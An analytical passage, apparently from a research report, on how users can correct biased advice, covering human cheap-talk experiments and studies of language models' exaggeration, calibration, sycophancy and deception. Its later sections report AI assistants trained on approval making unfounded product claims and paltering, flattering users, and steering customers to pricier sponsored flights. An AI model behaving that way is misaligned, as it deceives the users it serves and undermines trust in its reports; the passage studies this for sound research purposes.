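The two peaks suggest why a fixed correction doesn't work. An honest adviser says "5" when the state is 5. An adviser who wants the user to go 4 too high, and expects to be believed, says "5" when the state is 1. A user who subtracts 4 from both messages is right about the second adviser but 4 too low with the first, so the user needs to know an adviser's reporting rule as well as its motive. Cai and Wang could place about three-quarters of their players in categories like these, which also include users who believe every message.

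Such mismatches also help explain why average earnings came close to the theoretical prediction even though individual players departed from it, since some pairs earned more than predicted and others less. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among players in Taiwan.

Players might reveal so much only because most of these games make them send a number. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this by letting some advisers write freely. The state was a number from −100 to 100, and the adviser wanted the user to choose a number 40 or 80 above it. The correlation between the state and the user's choice was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers, so free text conveyed more information. Advisers got most of the benefit. When the bias was 80, free text raised their average payoff by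 $1.16 and the users' by a statistically insignificant 14 cents.

### Direct lies and evasions

Wording affects belief even when it gives users no information about the adviser's honesty. *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,615 participants in total. The state was red or blue, and the adviser gained if the user chose red. When the state was blue, the adviser could tell the truth or use one form of deception, which differed between groups: lying outright, claiming not to know, telling a partial truth or staying silent.

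Advisers were less willing to lie outright than to deceive by partial truth or silence, at least when the user would never find out. But users were most likely to choose red after an outright lie. Partial truths persuaded more people than silence or pretended ignorance did.

Users did not think advisers in one group were more likely to deceive than those in another, so perceived dishonesty doesn't explain why they discounted evasions. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that users tended to take messages at face value and followed those that pointed most clearly to a choice. A confident false answer may therefore do more damage than a vague one, even if a user who thought about the adviser's motives would have equal reason to doubt both.

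### Do warnings and experience help?

A warning about motives can fail even when it gives the direction of the bias. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the American population, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some heard that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, and others that it came from someone who wanted a low one. A third group heard that the number was random, and a fourth that its source might have wanted to push them "one way or another". The suggestions pulled answers strongly towards them, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

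Short runs of feedback didn't clearly help either. In the coin experiment, users learned the true value after each of the last three jars but earned less on those jars, $1.35 compared with $1.64, which could be due to chance. In the house experiment, two rounds of feedback made no clear difference. Neither experiment was a good test of learning. Users in the coin experiment got a randomly chosen adviser each time, so they couldn't learn any one adviser's bias, and those in the house experiment saw only two outcomes. But Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning even over 31 rounds in a session.

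Advisers can also exaggerate more as they gain experience. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two advisers with private motives sent messages to the same receiver, and their exaggeration grew over time. Competition did not have this effect in the promise game, but there the receivers knew what both advisers stood to gain, and nobody received feedback that could have taught them to exaggerate more.

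The two groups that discounted best had something other than a warning to guide them. Players in the promise game shared a convention about what a normal promise was. Large investors read recommendations for a living, could compare thousands of them with later share prices, and risked losing clients if they misread them. Knowing the motive helped the house buyers somewhat, but they had neither a convention nor a long record from which to judge how large the correction should be.

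### Learning the errors of an AI adviser

One person may ask the same AI system hundreds of questions, which can give them a longer record of its advice than they get from most human advisers. How much they learn from it depends on the pattern of errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people make repeated decisions with the help of a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. People found it easier to learn when to overrule the system if its errors followed a simple rule, and if it was always wrong when the rule applied. For example, a system that misjudges every blue square is easier to correct for than one that misjudges some blue squares and some large red ones.

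This fits the last section's point that complicated rules take longer to learn. But the experiment was about mistakes rather than slanted advice, and its participants could see when the system had been wrong, which people asking a chatbot for personal advice often can't.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied that more personal kind of advice. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, they discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or got no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

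Participants rated the AI adviser as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human one, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. They also rated it 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with their initial opinion and reassure them about it. The sycophancy rating matches the transcripts, in which 87% of AI advisers affirmed what the participant was doing or planning, compared with 47% of human advisers.

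| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Average amount suggested, when the adviser gave one | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

The differences in donations were not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that people saw through the flattery and discounted it. The two kinds of adviser suggested almost the same amounts, so there was little difference in advice for the donations to reflect. A moderate effect also remains possible, since the figures are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. Unlike the analysts and the coin-jar advisers, neither adviser had a stake in the outcome.

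The AI's suggestions also depended on the conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly to make the donation decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. It suggested far less in conversation, and they conclude that it had accommodated the user's perspective. A user who had measured the model's generosity beforehand by asking it directly would therefore have corrected its advice by the wrong amount.

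Participants who saw their adviser as more sycophantic tended to see that adviser as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. One would expect the opposite if users treated agreement as a possible bias and discounted it, though the correlation doesn't establish that agreement made the advisers seem more honest.

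## Do language models exaggerate by a constant amount?

In a simple numerical game, most language models exaggerate by adding their own nearly constant bias to the true number, and a user who knows the bias can subtract it. Their errors are less regular when they grade work or state how confident they are, and users can correct only part of those errors.

The game is Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, with a language model as the adviser. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model the state (a number between 0 and 1 with six decimal places), both sides' payoffs, and its own bias *b*, which was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12.

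Eight models sent 39,569 messages. Four were older models that answer directly (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Llama broke the format rules in 16% of its messages, so the pooled results exclude it. The researchers fitted a statistical decoder to estimate the state from each model's messages. The decoder took the place of an informed user, and no people took part.

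### The true number plus the bias

If the state was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, a typical report was "0.62". A line fitted to the reports as a function of the state had a slope of one and an intercept equal to the bias. With no bias, every model's reports matched the state. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of the state plus the bias.

The table gives the *normalized mutual information*, which is the information in the messages as a share of the maximum, calculated after sorting states and decoded numbers into 20 equal bins. It is 1 for full disclosure and 0 for an uninformative adviser.

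| Bias | Information, models | Information, equilibrium | Model's loss (median) | Model's loss if it told the truth | Model's loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0163 | 0.0144 | 0.0496 |

The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the decoder subtracted the shift. If the user's estimates are right on average, the model's loss is the user's loss plus *b*², so these figures imply that an informed user typically loses about 0.002 or less. At the highest bias, an informed user would lose 0.035 in equilibrium. Even a literal user of these models would lose less, 0.0144.

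The prompt's wording hardly mattered. One version was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one called it an adviser and stressed accurate and honest communication. Among the four older models, the payoff and honesty versions differed in informativeness by at most 0.04, and which was more informative depended on the decoder. The honesty version did not stop the exaggeration either, at least at the smallest bias, since the 99.5% figure covers all three versions.

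### Why the messages get less informative as the bias grows

A constant shift would lose no information, whatever its size, so something else must explain the fall from 0.96 to 0.82. One likely cause is that the user's number cannot exceed 1, so a model may report 1 whenever the state plus the bias would be higher. With a bias of 0.12, the model would then give the same report for all states above 0.88.

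That pooling would lower the information only to about 0.96 for a user who decoded perfectly. But the decoder fits a straight line to the reports, and a ceiling makes the true relationship nonlinear. The line therefore also puts many lower states in a neighbouring bin, which reduces the measured information to about 0.85. A ceiling could thus account for most of the loss at the highest bias, and much of that loss would come from the decoder rather than the messages.

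Results for the four older models partly fit this account. The slope of their reports fell from 1.00 with no bias to 0.90 with a bias of 0.12. A ceiling alone would lower it only to 0.96, so some models must have departed from the constant shift in other ways. In the fitted trends, as the bias rose from 0.01 to 0.12, informativeness fell by about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.24 for GPT-4o.

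The results also depend on using a decoder that can read numbers. On the older models' messages, a decoder that could read numbers scored 0.86 on average across the four positive biases, while two decoders that used only embeddings scored 0.30 and 0.24. The equilibrium average is 0.32, so a researcher with only the embedding decoders might have concluded that the models had become strategically vague.

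Even the number-reading decoder failed when the format changed. In one version of the game, GPT-5.5 often described the state by naming a range, and the decoder read the 7 in "Interval 7" on the same scale as a state of 0.51. Those messages scored 0.17 for informativeness with that decoder and 0.54 with a corrected one.

### Vague messages on request

That version of the game told the models how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the ranges lie. The reasoning models could often work out the rest:

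| Model | Messages that named a correct equilibrium range |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99%, depending on the bias |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% |
| The four older models | 0.5% at most |

In a further test, the researchers gave the models a number of ranges two higher than the maximum possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models almost never did.

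Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can use strategic vagueness but don't unless asked. However, the hint gave the models part of the solution, so the experiment shows that they can calculate the ranges but not that they would have thought of using them.

Avoiding vagueness wasn't a mistake either. With a bias of 0.01, a model's loss is 0.0001 if it discloses the state and 0.0034 in equilibrium, and the reasoning models did worse when they followed the hint. In the theory, advisers become vague because users keep adjusting to them. No user adjusted to the models in this study, because the researchers fitted the decoder after collecting the messages. We therefore can't tell from the study whether a model would exaggerate more once users began to discount its messages.

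### From numbers to ordinary advice

A chatbot discussing a business plan hasn't been told the plan's true quality or the size of its own bias, and it answers in sentences, so its distortions may take forms that a user can't subtract. In *Verification Required* (2026), models played a persuasion game in ordinary language. When lying carried no penalty, a Grok 4.1 model invented and exaggerated far more than it otherwise did. Under disclosure rules, it mostly stopped inventing but revealed only the favourable attributes.

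AI reviewers of scientific papers are an intermediate case, because they give a number but have to judge the papers' quality for themselves. As reported earlier, a constant correction removed most of the average inflation from one model's scores, while two other models gave weak and strong papers almost the same score. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found the second pattern in GPT-4o. When it reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7 out of 10, whatever human reviewers thought of them.

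In one comparison, a language model's ratings of papers written without detectable AI help were 1.6 points higher than human ratings on average, but only 0.7 points higher for accepted papers of the same kind. Subtracting 1.6 from every score would therefore leave the weakest papers overrated and many of the good ones underrated. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) likewise found that GPT-5-mini inflated the ratings of weaker papers but came closer to human reviewers on stronger ones.

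Compressing a scale doesn't necessarily destroy information. Suppose a reviewer compresses true scores from 1 to 10 into the range from 6 to 7, so that a paper worth 1 gets 6.00 and a paper worth 2 gets 6.11. A user can reverse the compression and recover the true scores. But if the reviewer then rounds to whole points, papers worth 1 to 5 all get a 6 and the rest get a 7. If all ten true scores are equally likely, the rounded scores keep only 1 of the original 3.32 bits of information.

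The problem was smaller when people were involved. Sharma and colleagues also looked at published reviews that people seemed to have written with AI help. These reviews rated the weakest papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other human reviews did, but rated better papers almost the same. The reviewers may have lowered the model's rating, or used the model only to write up their own opinion.

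The direction of a model's bias can also depend on the task. When GPT-4o read the human reviews of 230 papers and decided which to accept, it accepted 19%, while the conference had accepted 47%. A user who knew GPT-4o only as a generous reviewer would have corrected these decisions in the wrong direction. The decisions were still informative, since the conference had accepted all 44 papers that GPT-4o chose.

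Instructions affect where scores bunch. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AgentReview, another AI reviewing system, scored papers mainly between 4 and 6, probably because its instructions reserve a 7 or higher for exceptional papers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026), a Qwen model often gave papers the dataset's average score when it had no guidelines, but detailed criteria from a major conference spread its scores out. A wider spread is not necessarily more informative, because a reviewer who picked scores at random would produce one too.

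### Calibration and discrimination

Many models will state how confident they are in an answer. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It *discriminates* if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, confidence doesn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

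Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence for 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. It gives 70% confidence for the other 50 and gets 15 right. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and 40 in the second. A user who knows this can recover calibrated confidence by reading "90%" as 70% and "70%" as 30%.

The correction leaves discrimination unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.70 before and after. The high-confidence group contains 70% of the 50 right answers and 30% of the 50 wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has higher confidence with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the two tie with probability 0.42. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

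| Confidence in the two groups | Average gap from accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70%, as stated | 30 points | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 70% and 30%, corrected | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It improves with both calibration and discrimination.

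Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that any strictly increasing correction, which gives a higher stated confidence a higher corrected one, doesn't change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. Overconfidence of the kind in the first row of the table is an invertible distortion. The last row shows the opposite failure, an information-destroying distortion. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

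### How current models measure up

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate its probability of solving each. The model then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87, or 10%, although the probabilities it gave averaged 62%.

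| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The stated chances were far too high, but they ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 24% of the problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance and 7% of the rest, so a mathematician could use its forecasts to decide what to try first. The strength of this ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them from closely related proofs. The Brier score barely reflects the ranking. The forecasts scored 0.35, which is worse than the 0.09 that giving every problem a 10% chance would have scored.

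Newer models were better calibrated on another hard task, naming the person who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports these results, from which the last column follows:

| Model | Average confidence | Right overall | Right when confidence was at least 25% | Right when it was lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% | 76% | 4% |
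| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23% | 17% | 53% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% | 52% | 3% |

All four models discriminate well, but users would have to adjust Claude's confidence upwards and Gemini's downwards. They would have to adjust DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's much further down, because it averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time.

Other models' confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones because it is nearly always high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98% in a question-answering test, but only about 82% of its answers were right. A user can read 98% as 82%, but almost all of the answers had confidence of 90–100%, so the confidence did little to identify the wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more and was better calibrated.

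The same model can need different corrections for different questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of books, but slightly underconfident about questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. It tied for the best Brier score among the models, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

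How useful a model's confidence is also depends on when the user asks for it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence about mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, before it tried to solve them and 0.79 afterwards. No correction could have made the earlier confidence estimates useful for picking out the problems it would get right.

Confidence measures with similarly low calibration errors can differ greatly in discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence, including the model's own statement and the consensus in its behaviour. Their calibration errors were all around 0.04 and statistically indistinguishable. But consensus had more than twice the *resolution* of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed much more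 between high and low values of consensus than between high and low values of stated confidence.

Stated confidence can also leave out information that the model has. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that four models stated with confidence calculated from the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers. It found that stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and that both measures captured only part of a richer signal in the models' internal activity. A user who sees only the stated figure can't recover the rest of that signal by recalibrating.

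### Does a correction carry over to new topics?

A user who has learned to read "90%" as 70% on history questions might try the same rule on computer code. Afrin and Shihab tested whether such corrections transfer between topics, using models that judged another model's answers by stating the probability that each was correct. They fitted corrections on one topic and applied them to another, across eight topics that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and code.

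The corrections adjust the log-odds of the stated probability *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a stated 90% becomes 75% and a stated 70% becomes 60%. A stated 50% never changes, so temperature scaling could not have corrected GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts, which were all 50% or higher. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also shift all the forecasts up or down.

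For the eight small judges in the main experiment, whose uncorrected Brier score averaged 0.41, the results were:

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers it made worse | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.61 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another topic | −0.15 | 13% | 0.61 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another topic | −0.05 | 34% | 0.59 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the new topic | −0.17 | 9% | 0.61 |

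Borrowed corrections therefore helped on average, but Platt scaling made things worse a third of the time. In about a fifth of its fits, it also mapped almost all the judge's scores to a single value, which helps explain its lower AUROC.

Models that were already better judges had less to gain from recalibration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.23. Platt scaling worsened this score by 0.05 on average when fitted on another topic, but improved it by 0.05 and never made it worse when fitted on 16 answers from the new topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only frontier model in the study, and each topic had only 40 questions.

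Nobody can guarantee that a correction will work on a new topic without checking some answers from that topic. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple example. Suppose a judge gives every answer on the topic the same confidence, and the user doesn't know whether 25% or 75% of those answers are right. Any single figure the user substitutes will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of the two cases.

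Better calibration can also lead to worse decisions if the user keeps an old cutoff. In one test, a user accepted any answer with at least 50% confidence and received a penalty of 0.5 for each one they set aside. Platt scaling fitted on the other topics pushed many scores below the cutoff, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

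## Which distortions do most harm when an assistant is trained to please?

Training an assistant on its users' approval can teach it to say yes whatever the facts are, and users can't work out the facts from a "yes" they would have heard anyway. In an experiment with two small language models, such training removed about three-quarters of the information in their claims about products. The same experiment suggests, on weaker evidence, that selective truths harm customers more than unsupported claims do.

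### Liars and bullshitters

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit* that bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lies are. His reason was that a liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it has the desired effect.

In these terms, the adviser who always says the opposite of the truth is a consistent liar, and the one who praises every business plan is a bullshitter. Most real liars are harder to decode than the first adviser because they lie only when it suits them.

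Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, examined Frankfurt's claim using Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model. In their version, some advisers don't know the state and simply want the user to pick as high a number as possible, or as low a number as possible. The user knows how common these advisers are but can't tell which kind they have met. Suppose an informed adviser has a bias of 0.2, which leaves room for only two messages, "low" and "high". The user's average loss then works out as follows:

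| Uninformed advisers | States that an informed adviser calls "low" | User's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.10 | 0.061 |
| One in ten, wanting a high number | below 0.09 | 0.064 |
| One in ten, wanting a low number | below 0.23 | 0.054 |

Bullshit can therefore help the user if it pushes against the informed adviser's bias. When some advisers say "low" regardless of the facts, the user reacts less strongly to that message and picks 0.24 instead of 0.05. An informed adviser who wants a high number is then willing to say "low" in more states, which makes the two messages more informative. But an assistant that overpromises to please customers pushes in the same direction as a seller, which leaves the user worse off.

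### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's distinction into a number, the *Bullshit Index*. It compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe. To measure belief, the researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question about the fact and record the probability it gives to "yes". The index is

1 − |*r*|, where *r* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)) · (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/*σ*.

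Here *r* is the correlation between belief and claim, *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true, *μ*₁ is its average belief in those statements, *μ*₀ is its average belief in the statements it claims are false, and *σ* is the standard deviation of all its beliefs.

Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two products having a feature and 0.1 to each of two others. If it reports these beliefs honestly, *r* is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1)/0.4 = 1, and the index is 0. If it reverses every answer, *r* is −1 and the index is still 0.

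| Assistant | Claims about the four products | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 |
| Consistent liar | no, no, yes, yes | −1 | 0 |
| Oversells one product | yes, yes, yes, no | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Ignores its beliefs | yes, no, yes, no | 0 | 1 |

The absolute value gives the liar and the honest assistant the same score, because both base their claims fully on their beliefs. The index resembles mutual information in this respect, but it measures the link between claims and beliefs rather than between claims and facts, so an assistant that sincerely repeats its own mistakes gets a low score.

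The index is undefined for an assistant that answers "yes" about all four products, even though that assistant is as indifferent to truth as possible, because a correlation can't be calculated when the claims never vary. An honest assistant can also score above 0 if it is unsure. If its beliefs are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 and it claims yes, yes, no and no, its index is 0.14.

The very high index scores that Liang and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini (0.95) and GPT-4o (0.99) are hard to interpret because they come only from scenarios with a true unfavourable fact that the assistant should disclose. A perfectly honest assistant would disclose it every time, which would leave the index undefined. The paper also lists a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, which would give an index of 0.52 rather than 0.95.

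A low index doesn't make a model safe, either. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts and measured how strongly it still represented the true ones. The model became more misaligned when more of its belief in the truth survived, except when the false fact was about Pluto. A model that asserts what it represents as false may be easier to decode than one indifferent to the truth and still behave worse in other ways.

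### A shop assistant trained on approval

The main experiment in *Machine Bullshit* used Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b as shop assistants. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can see the prices of three products but not their features. The assistant has a list of the features, though some entries may be missing.

The trained versions of the models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They had gone through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In this case, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations before finding out whether the purchase met the customer's needs.

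To test the assistants, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest of the three products and varied what the list said about the wanted feature. They used 1,200 scenarios for each of three conditions: the product had the feature, the product lacked it, or the list didn't say. Another language model classified the assistant's answer as a claim that the feature was present, a denial or an expression of uncertainty. For Llama-3-8b, the results were:

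| What the list said | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed it, after | Denied it, before | Denied it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

Unfounded claims rose most where the assistant had no information. This fits another of Frankfurt's observations, that people bullshit when they have to speak on subjects they know too little about.

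The table also shows how much a customer could learn from the assistant's answer. Liang and colleagues do not report the figures below, which are calculated from their published percentages. The calculation assumes the three conditions are equally common, as they were in the test, so a perfect answer would carry log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of information.

| | Llama-3-8b, before | Llama-3-8b, after | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after |
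|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the answer (bits) | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Chance that the list confirms a claimed feature | 73% | 39% | 65% | 39% |
| Chance that the list confirms a denial | 75% | 79% | 65% | 64% |

After training, a "yes" from Llama-3-8b means a 39% chance that the list confirms the feature, a 34% chance that the list doesn't specify it and a 27% chance that the product lacks it. Each had a one in three chance before the customer asked, so even a customer who knows exactly how the assistant behaves learns little from a "yes". A "no" is as trustworthy as before, like bad news from a stock analyst who may be biased, but the assistant gives it in only 11% of cases, down from 27%.

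The models' answers seem to have been less accurate than their internal beliefs. Liang and colleagues found that the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). They conclude that the model had lost its commitment to reporting the facts more than it had become confused about them. Users could recover much of what the answers leave out if they could see the model's beliefs, but they see only the answers.

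Customers liked the trained assistant better and gave more than 80% of its responses the top satisfaction rating, even as their purchases got worse. The *RLHS* paper offers good evidence that the timing of the ratings caused this. When the simulated customer learned the outcome of the purchase before judging the conversation, training raised both satisfaction and the real value of the purchases. The remedy doesn't require perfect foresight, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

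Training for approval need not always have this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases agreement with users when agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. If raters reliably caught false promises, the same kind of training could make an assistant more honest.

### Which tactics cost customers most?

Liang and colleagues also looked for four tactics in the assistants' answers. *Paltering* means misleading someone with literally true statements. *Unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence, *weasel words* are vague qualifiers such as "may" or "some", and *empty rhetoric* is attractive language without substance. All four became more common after training in the shop. Paltering rose most (57.8%), followed closely by unverified claims (55.6%).

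To estimate the harm, the researchers scored each purchase. A product without the required feature scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. A regression then estimated how much the score changed when an answer contained a given tactic and the other three stayed the same:

| Tactic | Change in score, before training | Change in score, after training |
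|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

After training, paltering in an answer was associated with a drop in the score almost as large as the difference between buying nothing and buying an unsuitable product. Weasel words and empty rhetoric had no clear effect.

These figures don't establish that paltering caused the losses. Nobody assigned the tactics at random, and an assistant may palter most when no available product is suitable, which is also when customers are most likely to buy badly. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini model, also had instructions to look for true statements that omit key details, "thereby misleading the audience", and an answer that misleads customers is likely to lead to worse purchases almost by definition.

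The labels are also uncertain. In a check on 30 scenarios from a different test set, the judge matched the majority of ten human raters 70% of the time on paltering and 90% on unverified claims. The raters barely agreed with each other about paltering, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority whenever at least 80% of raters agreed, but those cases were easy to label.

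One of the paper's examples shows how hard the tactics are to separate. A customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. Two of the three listed models have one, and the filter type of the cheapest isn't given. Before training, the assistant names the two suitable models and recommends the cheaper one, at $302. After training, it recommends the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praises its bagless design, without mentioning that its filter type isn't listed. Liang and colleagues present this as paltering. But "may" is a weasel word, and the assistant also claims without evidence that the vacuum cleaner is popular with customers.

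It is therefore reasonable to hypothesise that paltering does more harm than unverified claims, but this isn't settled. The evidence for the rise in false claims is stronger, because the rise was large in both models and detecting it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a subtle tactic.

### What newer models do when told to please

Both Llama models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Studies of newer models have mostly changed the instructions rather than the training, so they show how an assistant responds when given a motive, but not what it would learn from being trained on approval. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026), for example, changing only the system-level objective made GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models less accurate and more deferential to users.

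In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested selective truth directly by giving models six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asking for a short summary to help someone decide. In one version, the model had no other goal. In the other, it worked for an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more people signing up. The study covered 160 scenarios and 12 models or model settings.

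The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. GPT-5.4 showed no net shift towards favourable facts. Llama 3.1 8B shifted the most, but only by the equivalent of one omitted unfavourable fact in every eleven summaries. The models changed the order and wording instead. With a goal, DeepSeek v4 in thinking mode put favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones 17 percentage points more often. All the models described the facts in more flattering terms, such as calling a cost of up to $8,900 "just $8,900".

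This kind of slant is easier to undo than an omission. A careful reader can ignore the order and the adjectives and still have all six facts, but can't recover a fact that the summary leaves out. Either distortion may mislead a hurried reader, though Giannouris and colleagues did not measure how the summaries affected readers.

### Sponsored recommendations

An assistant that carries advertising has advertisers to please as well as users. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and several studies have since examined how models behave when the company running them has sponsors.

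Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to help customers book flights. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour sponsoring airlines. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

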